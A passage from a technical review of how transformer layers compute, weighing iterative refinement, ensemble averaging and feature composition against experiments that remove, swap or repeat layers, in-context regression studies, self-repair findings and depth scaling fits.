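Transformer layers might overshoot because normalisation removes the stream's length from each sublayer's input, so the sublayer can't determine how large an update is needed. If the right correction is a tenth of the stream's length, it is 1 for a stream of length 10 and 2 for a stream of length 20, but the sublayer receives the same normalised input in both cases. Patrawala and colleagues consider that this could cause layers to write too much and the next layer to correct the excess. They reject it as the full explanation because the next layer reverses only part of the update, and because Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, which normalise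 the outputs of their sublayers, also show the effect. Neither argument rules out overshooting in some directions, and a sublayer with a normalised output still can't freely adjust the length of its update.

The measured Jacobian eigenvalues fit overshooting less well. In the example, the eigenvalue is -ηk, and repeated steps reverse direction only if it is below -1. The measured eigenvalues cluster around -1, where the second step would be zero, and around 0.5, where updates would move away from the minimum. Transformer layers have different weights, so they need not all step towards the same minimum, but gradient descent on one fixed quadratic can't explain everything Patrawala and colleagues found.

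A network whose layers only add lasting features fits the evidence even less well, at least in the five families that show the effect. The representation view can still hold if some features are temporary, such as an intermediate result that the next layer uses and then deletes. Patrawala and colleagues find such early deletion puzzling, because only one layer gets to use the feature. Deleting it later would let more layers use it.

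Measuring the loss along the reversed directions would help distinguish these readings. Let p be the part of a layer's update that the next layer reverses. One could scale p by a factor s, ranging from 0 to 1, and measure the loss with a tuned lens before the next layer runs. If the layer overshoots, the loss should be lowest at some s strictly between 0 and 1, because part of p helps but all of it is too much. If p consists of wrong candidates, the loss should be lowest at s = 0.

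If p is working material for the next layer, it may barely change the lens's output. Testing for this use would then require hiding p from the next layer and removing that layer's reversal of p, so that the total in the stream stayed the same. Any change in the rest of the next layer's output would show that it had used p. Testing the proposal hypothesis would also require identifying the rejected features, to see whether "thousand" is removed in one context and kept in another.

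### Regression, where the right algorithm is known

Layerwise refinement is easiest to study on a task with a known solution, such as *in-context regression*. Each prompt contains example pairs (x_1, y_1), (x_2, y_2) and so on, followed by a new x whose y the model has to predict. Every y in a prompt is the inner product of its x with the same hidden weight vector w. Each prompt has a different w, so the model can't memorise w during training and has to estimate it from the examples.

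This removes two difficulties of the earlier experiments. The examples contain all the information needed to compute the loss and its gradient, so a layer could take an actual gradient step without knowing the hidden answer. The ideal result is also known, because the least-squares solution best fits the examples.

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, studied simplified transformers without MLPs or the softmax in attention. They proved that the best possible one-layer model of this kind takes one step of *preconditioned* gradient descent:

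w_new = w - A∇R(w)

R(w) is half the average squared error on the examples, and the matrix A rescales the gradient so that the step can be longer in directions where the data vary little. A model with L layers and suitably restricted weights takes L of these steps.

Ahn and colleagues proved that, with further restrictions on the weights and data that vary equally in all directions, the best two-layer model takes two gradient steps, with a separate step size for each coordinate. For deeper models in general, they proved only that training could settle on a solution of this kind, not that it is the best one. In their experiments, three-layer models learned such a solution. The loss fell almost to zero, and the learned matrices approached the inverse of the data's covariance matrix, up to a scale factor. When the researchers loosened the restrictions, the layers also learned to transform the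 x values to make the next step easier. Even in this very simple setting, a layer can both improve the estimate and change the representation that later layers work with.

### Faster than gradient descent

In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) used a more realistic 12-layer model with the GPT-2 architecture. The vectors had 20 dimensions, and each prompt contained up to 40 examples. After training the model, they froze it and trained a new linear readout for each layer. The readouts' error fell progressively with depth.

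They then compared each layer's predictions with those of two algorithms after various numbers of steps. Gradient descent was one, and the other was an iterative form of Newton's method, which improves an estimate M of the inverse of a matrix S computed from the examples:

M_new = 2M - MSM

If S is the number 2, the right answer is M = 0.5. Starting from 0.3, Newton's method gives estimates of 0.42, 0.4872 and 0.4997. Each step squares the relative error, which falls from 40% to 16%, 2.6% and 0.07%. Gradient descent with the same first step would multiply the error by 0.4 every time, so it would need seven steps to reach the accuracy that Newton's method reaches in three.

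From layer 3 to layer 9, each transformer layer made about as much progress as three iterations of Newton's method. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match these layers grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers equaled hundreds of steps. The last few layers changed little because the model was already close to the least-squares solution.

A harder version of the task gave the same result. Fu and colleagues made the variance of the data 100 times as large in half of the directions as in the other half. This slowed gradient descent, which needed about 2,000 steps, while the transformer still performed about as well as 21 Newton iterations. They also trained an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads its input one item at a time, and its predictions did not improve from layer to layer. Training stacked layers on this task is therefore not enough to produce refinement.

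Fu and colleagues don't claim that the transformer runs this exact form of Newton's method, since another fast algorithm, BFGS, matched the transformer in a similar way. They proved that a transformer can carry out k Newton iterations with k + 8 layers, but the trained model must do something else, because its 12 layers would allow only four iterations under that construction. The evidence shows how fast the predictions improve and how closely they resemble those of the algorithms, but not which operations a layer performs. It also doesn't show whether neighbouring updates oppose each other in such a model, and they don't have to, since Newton's method in the example approaches 0.5 from one side.

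### Classification with softmax attention

Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, extended this work from predicting numbers to sorting examples into two classes, with labels y of +1 or -1. The model estimates a weight vector θ whose inner product with x has the same sign as y. Writing z_i for y_i x_i, the loss on n examples is

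L(θ) = (1/n) Σ e^(-θ·z_i)

An example adds little to the loss if θ classifies it correctly by a wide margin, and a lot if θ gets it wrong. Dividing the gradient by the loss gives

∇L/L = -Σ s_i z_i, with s_i = e^(-θ·z_i) / Σ_j e^(-θ·z_j)

Softmax attention computes the weights s_i if the match score for example i is -θ·z_i. A layer that adds α Σ s_i z_i to θ therefore takes one step of *normalised* gradient descent, with no approximation. If two examples have θ·z equal to 0 and 2, their attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so the layer attends mostly to the example that θ classifies less well.

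In this construction, one fixed part of the residual stream holds θ from the first layer to the last, and every layer improves it. This is a plain case of feature identity, although Greff and colleagues' definition also requires the estimate to be unbiased, which this construction does not. The construction also satisfies the iterative inference view if the loss is measured on the examples in the prompt and the steps are small enough.

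Zhang and Cao also showed that training can find such a layer. They trained one layer to imitate a single step of ordinary gradient descent, and it learned the normalised version. They suggest that transformers may discover algorithms different from the ones they learn from. A simpler explanation is that softmax weights sum to one, so the layer can't reproduce changes in the gradient's overall size. It learned a step size close to gradient descent's step size multiplied by the typical loss, which makes the two steps almost the same on an average prompt.

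Applying the trained layer repeatedly gave a deeper model with shared weights. Its estimates stayed very close to those of normalised gradient descent and improved faster than those of ordinary gradient descent, including on data from distributions not used in training. Zhang and Cao also trained models of 5, 10 and 20 layers with shared weights from scratch, without a gradient descent teacher. The deeper models reached a lower loss, and the weights of the 20-layer model had the predicted structure.

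### From regression to language

These experiments show that transformers can learn to refine an estimate from layer to layer, but under conditions that strongly favour it. The models are trained on a single task, and the only useful thing to compute is one weight vector. Zhang and Cao also reserve a place for that vector in the input and use attention without MLPs. In the more realistic model of Fu and colleagues, the estimate starts to improve steadily only at layer 3, so the first layers may be preparing the data.

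Language models can also learn from examples in a prompt, but it is unclear whether they do so in this way. Fu and colleagues cite one study that found similarities to gradient descent and another that argued against the comparison. Most text also doesn't consist of examples of a single rule. To continue "Abraham" with "Lincoln", a model has to retrieve a fact from its weights, and further optimisation on the prompt would not supply it.

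## What happens when transformer layers are removed, reordered or repeated

Removing a layer cannot decide between the ensemble view and the iterative estimation view, because both predict mild damage. In the ensemble view the network loses some of its many paths, and in the iterative estimation view its estimate becomes a little less accurate. Both views also predict that swapping two neighbouring layers does little harm. Repeating a layer is a better test. If every layer applies much the same operation to an unfinished estimate, as each step of gradient descent does, running a layer twice adds a step, which should improve the estimate or at least do no harm.

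This prediction requires the layers to share an operation. Greff and colleagues also allow each layer to contribute a separate estimate, in which case repetition doesn't help. Suppose 18 layers average 18 independent estimates. If the last layer runs twice and produces the same estimate both times, the weight of that estimate nearly doubles, from 5.6% to 10.8%. The variance of the average rises by about 5%, almost as much as the 6% rise from removing the layer.

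| What the layers do | Remove one | Swap two neighbours | Repeat one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each builds on the one before | severe damage | severe damage | damage |
| Form many independent paths | mild damage | mild damage | mild damage |
| Add separate estimates of the same features | mild damage | mild damage | mild damage |
| Share one refining operation | mild damage | almost no effect | improvement or no effect |

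If layers' updates are small compared with the residual stream, removing, reordering or repeating layers will be fairly harmless whatever the layers compute, so large effects are more informative than small ones.

### Removing and swapping layers

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models without retraining. The models kept 72 to 95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. But deleting or swapping the first layer made every model spread its probability over a great many tokens. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, but the GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions. An appendix to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports an earlier test in which removing any layer but the first barely raised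 perplexity.

Lad and colleagues infer that the first layer is an extension of the embedding and converts token vectors into the format the other layers use. This agrees with Greff and colleagues, who expect the block that supplies the initial estimate to matter most.

Swapping two adjacent middle layers did less harm than deleting one. Lad and colleagues take this to suggest that some of the layers' operations can run in either order. But small updates would produce the same result. Suppose one layer adds 0.1x² to its input x, the next adds 0.1x, and the input is 1. The output is 1.21 in the normal order and 1.221 in the swapped order. Deleting either layer leaves 1.1. Deletion changes the output ten times as much as the swap because it removes a whole update, while the swap changes only the part of each update that depends on the other.

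A layer may still be building features even if the model tolerates its removal. Lad and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the residual stream to judge whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. The classifiers did best in the middle layers, where the logit lens still gave very uncertain predictions. The model had apparently computed the word's meaning by the middle layers, before using it to make predictions.

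Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, skipped, reversed or randomly reordered runs of layers in the middle of the 32-layer Llama2-7B. Performance on a mix of benchmarks fell gradually as they skipped or reordered more layers. Running the layers in the wrong order did less damage than skipping them, and a random order did less damage than a full reversal. So a middle layer can still contribute something useful when its input comes from a layer it doesn't normally follow. Performance fell more in Pythia-6.9B, especially when the order changed.

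Sun and colleagues also ran the middle layers in parallel, giving each one the same input and averaging their outputs. No middle layer could then use another's work. This did less harm than skipping the layers, and sending the average through the same layers again for a few more passes helped further. The best number of passes was roughly proportional to the number of layers, which arithmetic can explain. With M layers, the average output is

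x + (1/M)(F_1(x) + ... + F_M(x))

One pass therefore adds only 1/M of the combined update, and it takes about M passes to restore its full size. With three passes, this arrangement was the least harmful of those Sun and colleagues compared. Every pass applies the same blend of all the middle layers, so for many tasks their order seems to matter much less than having all of them.

### Mathematics depends on particular layers

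Nearly all of these changes hurt performance on mathematics and abstract reasoning the most. In one example from Sun and colleagues, the parallel version of Llama2-7B had to find the total cost of three sets of clothes. It set up the right multiplications but got 50.50 instead of 49.50 for 16.50 × 3, and 142 instead of 126 for 42 × 3. These wrong answers are roughly the right size, as one might expect if running the layers in sequence normally refines a rough estimate, but this is only one example.

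Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, removed one layer at a time from Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Apart from the first layers, which the models need to produce coherent text, a few layers were especially important for mathematics. Removing layer 23 of Qwen, or layer 15 or 18 of Llama, cut accuracy on mathematics problems by 60 to 80%. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the most damaging single removal cut accuracy by only 10 to 30%. The same layers were critical for mathematics in the original models and after each of three kinds of further training.

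The contrast could be due to the number of steps. A model solves a word problem in many steps, and one mistake can make the answer wrong. If a lesion leaves each of ten steps correct 90% of the time, about 35% of the solutions will be right, compared with 90% of the answers to one-step questions.

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) ruled this out as the whole explanation in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*. They gave models questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and looked only at the first token of the answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing a layer near the middle substantially lowered accuracy on 200 of these questions, so the removal had damaged the arithmetic itself. In Qwen, removing layer 23 also led to many more unbalanced parentheses in code. Summaries of news articles mostly stayed as good as before.

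When Shrestha and colleagues removed several layers from Llama, its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, fell from 79.3% to 0.9%. Training the shortened model on problems of the same kind raised its accuracy to only 51.5%.

These results are evidence against the idea that all middle layers are interchangeable. They fit the representation view for the few critical layers, which may compute something that later layers depend on and cannot easily replace. But they don't support the strict version of that view, in which every layer builds on the one before it, because removing a single one of the other layers usually did much less harm, even on mathematics.

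### Later layers make up for a missing one

Removing a layer may also do little harm because later layers compensate. Comparing the layer's direct and total effects on a token's logit can reveal this. The *direct effect* is the amount the layer's own update adds to the logit, which is well defined because the final stream is a sum of updates, provided the scale of the final normalisation is held fixed. The *total effect* is how much the logit changes when the layer is removed and all later layers respond.

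If no later layer responds, the two effects are equal in size. If later layers depend on the missing update, the total effect should be larger. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that it was usually smaller. They tested a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They replaced an attention sublayer's output with the output it produced on a different prompt, rather than with zeros.

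In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the model's top token, also lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. McGrath and colleagues call the increase in the later attention layer the Hydra effect, and the general phenomenon *self-repair*. The model was trained without dropout or stochastic depth, so training with missing parts can't explain the effect.

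Self-repair is evidence against independent paths, because the remaining layers change their outputs when a layer is removed. Patrawala and colleagues saw the same kind of dependence between neighbouring layers.

Removing a layer measures only the part of its contribution that the rest of the network can't replace, so a small effect is weak evidence that the layer did little. If a layer adds 1 to the logit of the right answer and later layers restore 70% of that when it is removed, the logit falls by only 0.3. Removing a layer that adds 0.3 and gets no such compensation produces the same drop.

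Refinement would produce self-repair without any special mechanism. Suppose each layer halves the remaining error, which starts at 8. Three layers reduce it to 4, then 2, then 1, so the first layer removes 4 units and the other two remove 3. Without the first layer, the other two apply the same rule to an error of 8 and remove 6 units, leaving 2. They remove 3 units more than before, which makes up for three quarters of the missing update.

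### Self-repair without refinement

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found less tidy causes of self-repair. They replaced the outputs of single attention heads in several model families, using ordinary text from the training data. Later parts of the network often compensated, but rarely in full. The amount of compensation varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the right answer's score rose after the replacement.

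Some of the repair came from the final normalisation, which divides the stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. Suppose that the right token has a logit of 10, that the head contributes 0.5 of it, and that the remaining stream grows by 2%. The change in the logit is then

0.02 × 10 - 1.02 × 0.5 = -0.31

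This is a repair of 0.19, or 38% of the head's direct effect, even though no later layer contributed to it. By a rough measure, normalisation made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers.

Another cause is what Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. Suppose a head raises a token's logit by 1 and a later neuron, responding to the head, lowers it by 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's reduction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The neuron stops cancelling the head's effect rather than replacing it, much as a layer stops reversing the previous layer's update when that update is missing. In many cases a few neurons produced much of this effect, but they differed from prompt to prompt.

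Rushing and Nanda still think iterative inference may explain part of self-repair. Several heads might be able to do the same task, with the earliest marking it as done. If that head were missing, the task would not be marked as done, and a later head would do it. As evidence, they describe "backup" heads that copy a name when an earlier head fails to. These heads also start copying names if they receive the stream that the earlier head normally reads.

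Rushing and Nanda also added a head's output back into the stream that the same head reads. Some heads then contributed less, as expected if they detect that their task is already done, but others contributed more. The heads that attend to the previous token, and the induction heads that depend on them, did not seem to be repaired at all, though Rushing and Nanda call this observation anecdotal. This observation agrees with the earlier evidence that induction works in separate steps rather than by gradual refinement.

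### Running the layers of an ordinary model again

If a layer contributes less once it has made its correction, repeating it should be harmless, but if it adds more each time, repetition should make the residual stream overshoot. Sun and colleagues tested this by replacing a run of middle layers in Llama2-7B with copies of the centre layer. This did far more harm than any other change they tried, including skipping the same layers. The hidden states drifted away from those that later layers normally receive, and their variance grew sharply in the last two layers.

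Replacing layers with copies of another layer does more damage than skipping them. Both remove the original layers, so the extra damage must come from the repetition. The model also did worse than usual when Sun and colleagues kept every layer but ran layers two or three times.

Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, repeated groups of neighbouring layers instead of a single layer. They tried every start and end point in Gemma 2 2B, running each group three times. Accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of identifying what a pronoun refers to, was always below the unmodified model's 68.75%, and sometimes fell almost to chance.

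Their remedy was to average the state after each repetition with the earlier ones. If h_0 is the normal state after the chosen layers and h_1 the state after running them once more, the average is

(h_0 + h_1)/2 = h_0 + (h_1 - h_0)/2

so the model takes only half of the extra step. Lys and colleagues used WinoGrande to choose which layers to repeat, settling on layers 10 to 13 in the smallest model and on similar depths in the others. They then compared this method with adding random noise of the same size. The table shows some of the resulting accuracies in percent.

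| Test | Model | Normal | Averaged repetition | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | Gemma 2 2B | 68.75 | 69.53 | 68.51 |
| GSM8K | Gemma 2 2B | 25.02 | 26.00 | 24.79 |
| GSM8K | Gemma 2 9B | 68.46 | 68.52 | 68.33 |
| ARC Easy (science questions) | Llama 3 8B | 77.69 | 77.31 | 77.57 |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | Llama 3 8B | 34.50 | 33.95 | 33.74 |

Across 17 combinations of model and test, accuracy rose in 12, fell in 4 and stayed the same in 1. Every change was smaller than the stated margin of error. The true uncertainty may be lower, since both versions of each model were tested on the same questions, but Lys and colleagues don't report a question-by-question comparison. The gains on WinoGrande are also partly due to choosing the layers using that test.

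Lys and colleagues conclude that extra refinement is possible and that uncontrolled repetition fails because it takes the stream outside its normal range. The results were better than with noise, which suggests that the extra step tends to point in a useful direction. But averaging also makes the step smaller and therefore less likely to do harm, like the rescaling that Jastrzębski and colleagues used when they repeated the last block of their ResNet.

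Other methods choose the repetitions more flexibly. *Training-Free Looped Transformers* (2026) reports that unmodified models improve when repeated layers are treated as steps in numerically solving a differential equation. Li, Li and Zhou (2025), in *Skip a Layer or Loop it?*, vary the sequence of layers by question, skipping some layers and repeating others. Finding one good sequence among many for a particular question is a weaker result than finding that repetition helps in general.

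### Models that grew by copying their layers

Whether repetition helps can depend on how the model was trained. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *From Growing to Looping*, compared ordinary language models with *depth-grown* ones, which start shallow and get deeper during training by copying layers in the middle. The copies have separate weights and can diverge, and each layer still runs only once.

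Kapl and colleagues repeated blocks of four middle layers in trained models. This increased the grown models' accuracy up to twofold on a task that involves copying words. One repetition brought most of the gain, two usually gave the best result, and further repetitions lowered accuracy. The ordinary model rarely benefited.

The grown models had never been trained to run layers more than once, so their layers must have still had enough of an operation in common for a second run to help. The ordinary model is better evidence of what layers normally compute, and the prediction mostly failed for it. However, it could learn to use repetition. When Kapl and colleagues repeated one block during the last 15% of training, which also included more mathematics, the model scored 12.6% on GSM8K, compared with 10.6% after the same training without repetition.

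They also trained a model that runs the same four layers six times. Swapping single layers damaged this fully looped model much more than the ordinary or grown ones, yet it is the only one of the three that certainly repeats the same operation. That operation is carried out by the whole block of four layers, and each layer may have its own role in it. Swapping two layers within a round therefore breaks the operation, while swapping two whole rounds would change nothing because they are identical. This makes tolerance to swapping single layers a poor test of whether a network iterates.

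Scores for models with the same layer width show what the looped model gained and lost by sharing its weights.

| Model | Copying words and tracking variables | Factual questions from memory | Mathematics word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, run once | 16.6 | 10.4 | 2.2 |
| 4 layers, run six times | 33.8 | 15.1 | 3.4 |
| 24 separate layers | 34.6 | 18.6 | 13.6 |

A model that ran four layers six times copied words and tracked variables almost as well as one with 24 separate layers, but did much worse on word problems. It also did worse on factual questions, which Kapl and colleagues relate to earlier findings that a model's capacity for knowledge depends on how many separate weights it has.

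### Tables and images

Models that make predictions from tables of data are a more favourable case for refinement. They receive labelled examples and classify new ones, as in the in-context learning experiments. In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) skipped, repeated and swapped layers in six such models and tested them on 49 two-class datasets.

Skipping an early layer did the most harm, while skipping a middle or late one did little or none. After a middle or late layer was skipped, predictions often got worse at first, then recovered over the next few layers, another case of self-repair. Repeating certain layers slightly improved two of the six models, LimiX-16M and the first version of TabPFN. These improvements are some of the best evidence that layers in ordinary transformers share an operation, though they were small and confined to particular layers. Swapping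 layers harmed these models more than it harms language models, which suggests that their layers do not all do the same thing.

Balef and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the states after one layer and tested it on the states after another. The classifiers transferred better from earlier layers to later ones than in the other direction. They conclude that each layer adds new features and keeps the old ones. But less noise in the later layers could produce the same asymmetry, because a classifier trained on rough estimates should work well on more accurate ones, while one trained on accurate estimates may fail on rough ones.

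Among small models trained from scratch, a model with one layer did clearly worse than one with six. But running the one layer six times, in both training and use, brought it almost to the six-layer model's performance with about 20% of the parameters. So refinement by a single repeated operation is sufficient for this task at this scale. The ordinary six-layer model may not work this way, though, since training can reach the same accuracy with six different operations.

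*Block-Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers* (2025) found that the layers of image transformers fall into a few phases, with similar hidden states inside each phase. It then trained a recurrent network to imitate DINOv2, a widely used image model, using only two distinct blocks that run repeatedly. On ImageNet photographs, a simple classifier using the recurrent network's features was 96% as accurate as one using DINOv2's.

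The substitute has newly trained weights, so its success shows that two repeated blocks can approximately reproduce what the original layers do together. It does not show that one could repeat an original layer in place of its neighbours, which did so much damage in Llama2-7B. A repeated block can also perform different computations in each round, as Schwarzschild and colleagues found. *One Block, Multiple Depths* (2026) adds that the published substitutes still need several distinct blocks, are trained using the original network's intermediate features, and perform worse than the original.

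## Does extra depth average errors or build new computations?

Deeper language models generally perform better. Csordás and colleagues found that depth predicted the leaderboard scores of 132 open base models even when they controlled for width. Extra layers might help by letting a model carry out computations with too many steps for a shallower one, as the representation view suggests. They might instead let it carry out the same computation more accurately, through refinement or averaging.

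### The second half of the network

Csordás and colleagues took most of their measurements from Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, as it processed ten GSM8K problems. They compared the length of each layer's update with that of the residual stream. The ratio held roughly steady through the first half of the network and dropped sharply near the middle, especially for attention. It rose again only in the last few layers.

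The cosine between the update and the stream changed at about the same depth. It was near zero in the first layer, then mostly positive, then mostly negative until the middle of the network, and positive after that. Csordás and colleagues interpret a negative cosine as erasing features and a positive one as strengthening them. But an update that points exactly along the stream only makes it longer, and the final normalisation removes the extra length. Strengthening therefore matters only if it favours some features over others.

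To see which layers build on each other, they skipped one layer and measured how much each later layer's update changed, as a fraction of its normal length. Skipping a layer in the first half changed later updates a lot, while skipping one in the second half changed them little. Yet the late layers affected the output probabilities about as much as the early ones did. The late layers, unlike the early ones, seem to do useful work without depending much on one another, as the ensemble view predicts.

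In a variant of this experiment, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only up to some position in the text and measured the effect on later positions. Skipping layers in the second half of the model had almost no effect on those positions, except for a few layers at the very top. Some decline with depth is unavoidable, because what a layer writes at one position can reach later positions only through attention in the layers above it. But a layer just past the middle still has almost 40 layers above it, so this does not explain a sharp drop at that point. The logit lens also began to agree with the final output at about the same depth. They conclude that the second half mostly refines the next-token prediction and computes little that later tokens can use.

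Ten problems are a small sample, and the skipping results are maxima over positions and prompts, so a single unusual token can determine a value. However, the pattern recurred in the 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 and, less strongly, in Qwen 3 8B and 14B. Qwen 3 32B was an exception, as its early layers hardly built on each other's results from earlier positions, and it started to combine information across positions only around layer 40.

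### Do harder questions use later layers?

If a model solves a problem by composing intermediate results, problems with more steps should make more use of the later layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a *depth score*, the average layer number weighted by each layer's importance e_l:

d = Σ l e_l / Σ e_l

The score is the average layer number, weighted by each layer's importance, which is how much skipping the layer affects later positions. Three layers of importance 2, 1 and 1 give a score of 1.75, and reversing their order gives 2.25. The score stayed flat across the five difficulty levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, and across questions with different numbers of hops in the MQuAKE dataset. Each level had 20 examples.

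A flat score is weaker evidence against composition than it seems. The score leaves out a late layer's effect on the next-token prediction, which is what the second half of the network mainly affects. A model that writes out its solution can also handle a harder problem by writing more steps, without needing more depth for any one step.

Another experiment tested how long the model needed a given token by replacing the residual stream at that token with an uninformative average from a chosen layer onward. In an arithmetic problem, the model needed all the numbers until about the middle of the network, including those that enter the calculation last. Csordás and colleagues see no sign of step-by-step composition in this. But the model could be copying all the numbers to the final position by the middle layers and then combining them there in sequence. The main evidence against this is that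 late layers depend only weakly on one another.

### Is a deep model a stretched shallow one?

Csordás and colleagues also compared a shallow model with a deep one. They trained a linear map from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B (28 layers) to every layer of Qwen 2.5 14B (48 layers) and measured how well each map predicted the larger model's residual stream. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so layer 14 of the small model corresponded to roughly layer 24 of the large one. If the large model did the same things as the small one in its first 28 layers and then something new, layer 14 would have matched layer 14, and the last 20 layers would have been hard to predict.

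The larger model thus seems to spread much the same computation over more layers. Part of the match is inevitable, since both models begin with the current token and end by predicting the next one. The match in the middle layers is more informative, but it comes from only one pair of models because training the maps took 80 GPU-days.

A stretched computation could still consist of several different steps, each spread over more layers. One can measure how quickly the loss falls as layers are added to find out what those layers do within a step.

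### Three ways for depth to lower the loss

In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways a network might use its layers. In *compositional assembly*, each layer builds more abstract features from those of earlier layers, as in the representation view. In *procedural assembly*, the layers take small steps along a smooth path from input to output. In *ensemble averaging*, many layers make similar contributions with different errors that partly cancel.

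Procedural assembly comes from the theory of *neural differential equations*. Suppose that the hidden state h changes continuously over a time s from 0 to 1, at a rate f(h, s). A computer can approximate the path by dividing the time into n short steps:

h(s + 1/n) = h(s) + f(h(s), s)/n

Euler's method approximates the solution of a differential equation in small steps, each of which has the form of a residual block. With more layers, the steps are shorter and follow the exact solution more closely. For example, if h starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its own value, it should reach about 2.718 after one unit of time. Ten steps give 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.594, and twenty give 1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.653, so doubling the number of steps roughly halves the error.

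Liu and colleagues relate errors in the hidden state to the loss by noting that the gradient is zero at the best final state. Near that state, the loss therefore rises with the square of the distance from it.

In ensemble averaging, each of n layers contributes an error of size about 1/n. If the errors are independent, their squares add up:

n × (1/n)² = 1/n

The part of the loss that depends on depth is then proportional to 1/n. If all the errors pointed the same way, their sum would not shrink with depth.

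In procedural assembly, a step of length 1/n misses the smooth path by about 1/n², because the rate of change itself changes by about 1/n during the step. With independent errors, the squares add up to

n × (1/n²)² = 1/n³

and if the errors all point the same way, the squared total is (n × 1/n²)² = 1/n². Doubling the depth therefore halves the depth term of the loss under averaging, and divides it by eight or four under smooth dynamics. Composition gives no general formula, since the benefit of another level of features depends on the data.

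The cube is a less obvious prediction than the square. In the example above, every step errs in the same direction, so doubling the number of steps cuts the squared error only to about a quarter. But a trained network can adjust its steps so that their errors offset each other, and Liu and colleagues found an exponent near 3 in small networks.

### How the loss of real models falls with depth

Liu and colleagues estimated the exponent from the Chinchilla models, language models of many sizes that DeepMind trained to study scaling. They fitted

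loss = c_m/m^a + c_n/n^b + c_D/D^d + L_0

where m is the width, n the number of layers, D the number of training tokens and L_0 the loss that no model can avoid. They dropped the 40 points with the highest losses, most of them from early in training, and kept 203. The depth exponent b came out at 1.2 ± 0.3. If the first and last layers have special roles, n - 2 is a better count of the layers that average, and using it gave 1.1 ± 0.2.

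Taken at face value, the first estimate is six standard errors below an exponent of 3 and almost three below an exponent of 2. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is an assumption, and it has seven free parameters. The wider Chinchilla models are also deeper, so the width term can absorb part of the effect of depth. The average error of 0.4% shows that the formula describes the total loss well, but not that it divides the loss correctly between width and depth, which is harder. Liu and colleagues also refitted the formula to 200 resampled versions of the data and got an average exponent of 1.01, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Such refits should scatter around the original estimate about as widely as its standard error, but these varied far less, so the true uncertainty is hard to judge.

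Later work has not settled the exponent. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, show that losses from Pythia and Chinchilla are consistent with a depth term of 1/n, but they fixed the exponents in advance. They note that Pythia's range of sizes is too narrow to be conclusive about depth. In the Farseer models, width is exactly proportional to depth, so their effects cannot be separated. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that neither its own fit nor Liu and Gore's separately measures the error from imperfect processing.

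If the width and depth exponents are both 1, the best ratio of width to depth is the same for any number of parameters. Liu and Gore put this ratio at about 64 for Chinchilla. At this ratio, limited width accounts for two thirds of the loss due to limited model size, and limited depth accounts for one third. But any ratio from about 20 to 180 keeps the reducible loss less than 5% above its minimum.

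### Small, even turns

Since several mechanisms can produce the same exponent, Liu and colleagues also measured the angle between the hidden states before and after each layer, using about two million tokens of web text. In Pythia 410M, which has 24 layers, the first and last layers turned the hidden state by almost 90 degrees, while most layers in between each turned it by about 26 degrees. In deeper Pythia models the middle layers turned it less, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. Qwen 2.5 and OPT models behaved similarly, although several of the last layers in OPT seemed to have a special role.

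Liu and colleagues expected that if layers composed features, the representations of simple inputs would stop changing early. Only 0.4% of tokens did so in Pythia 410M, and those they checked were the first tokens of documents. They take this as evidence against composition in most layers. The result counts against a version of composition in which each layer handles one level of abstraction and simple inputs skip the higher levels. But a transformer has no mechanism for stopping early, and a model that composes features may keep changing every token's representation through the last layer. The smaller turns in deeper models are better evidence, because we would not expect them if a deep model shared its early layers with a shallow one and then added new levels.

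They measured the angle between neighbouring updates to tell averaging from smooth dynamics. Neighbouring updates on a smooth path should point in nearly the same direction, but the angles were large. Large angles do not rule out averaging. Layers that estimate the same thing should agree to some extent, but slight agreement can be enough when there are many layers. If 22 updates of equal length each have a cosine of only 0.05 with every other one (an angle of 87 degrees), their shared component accounts for more than half of the squared length of their sum.

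However, independent estimates of one target cannot oppose each other on average, so they do not explain angles above 90 degrees. Patrawala and colleagues found that neighbouring layers in several language models correct each other, so the errors of those layers are probably not independent.

### Small networks with a known answer

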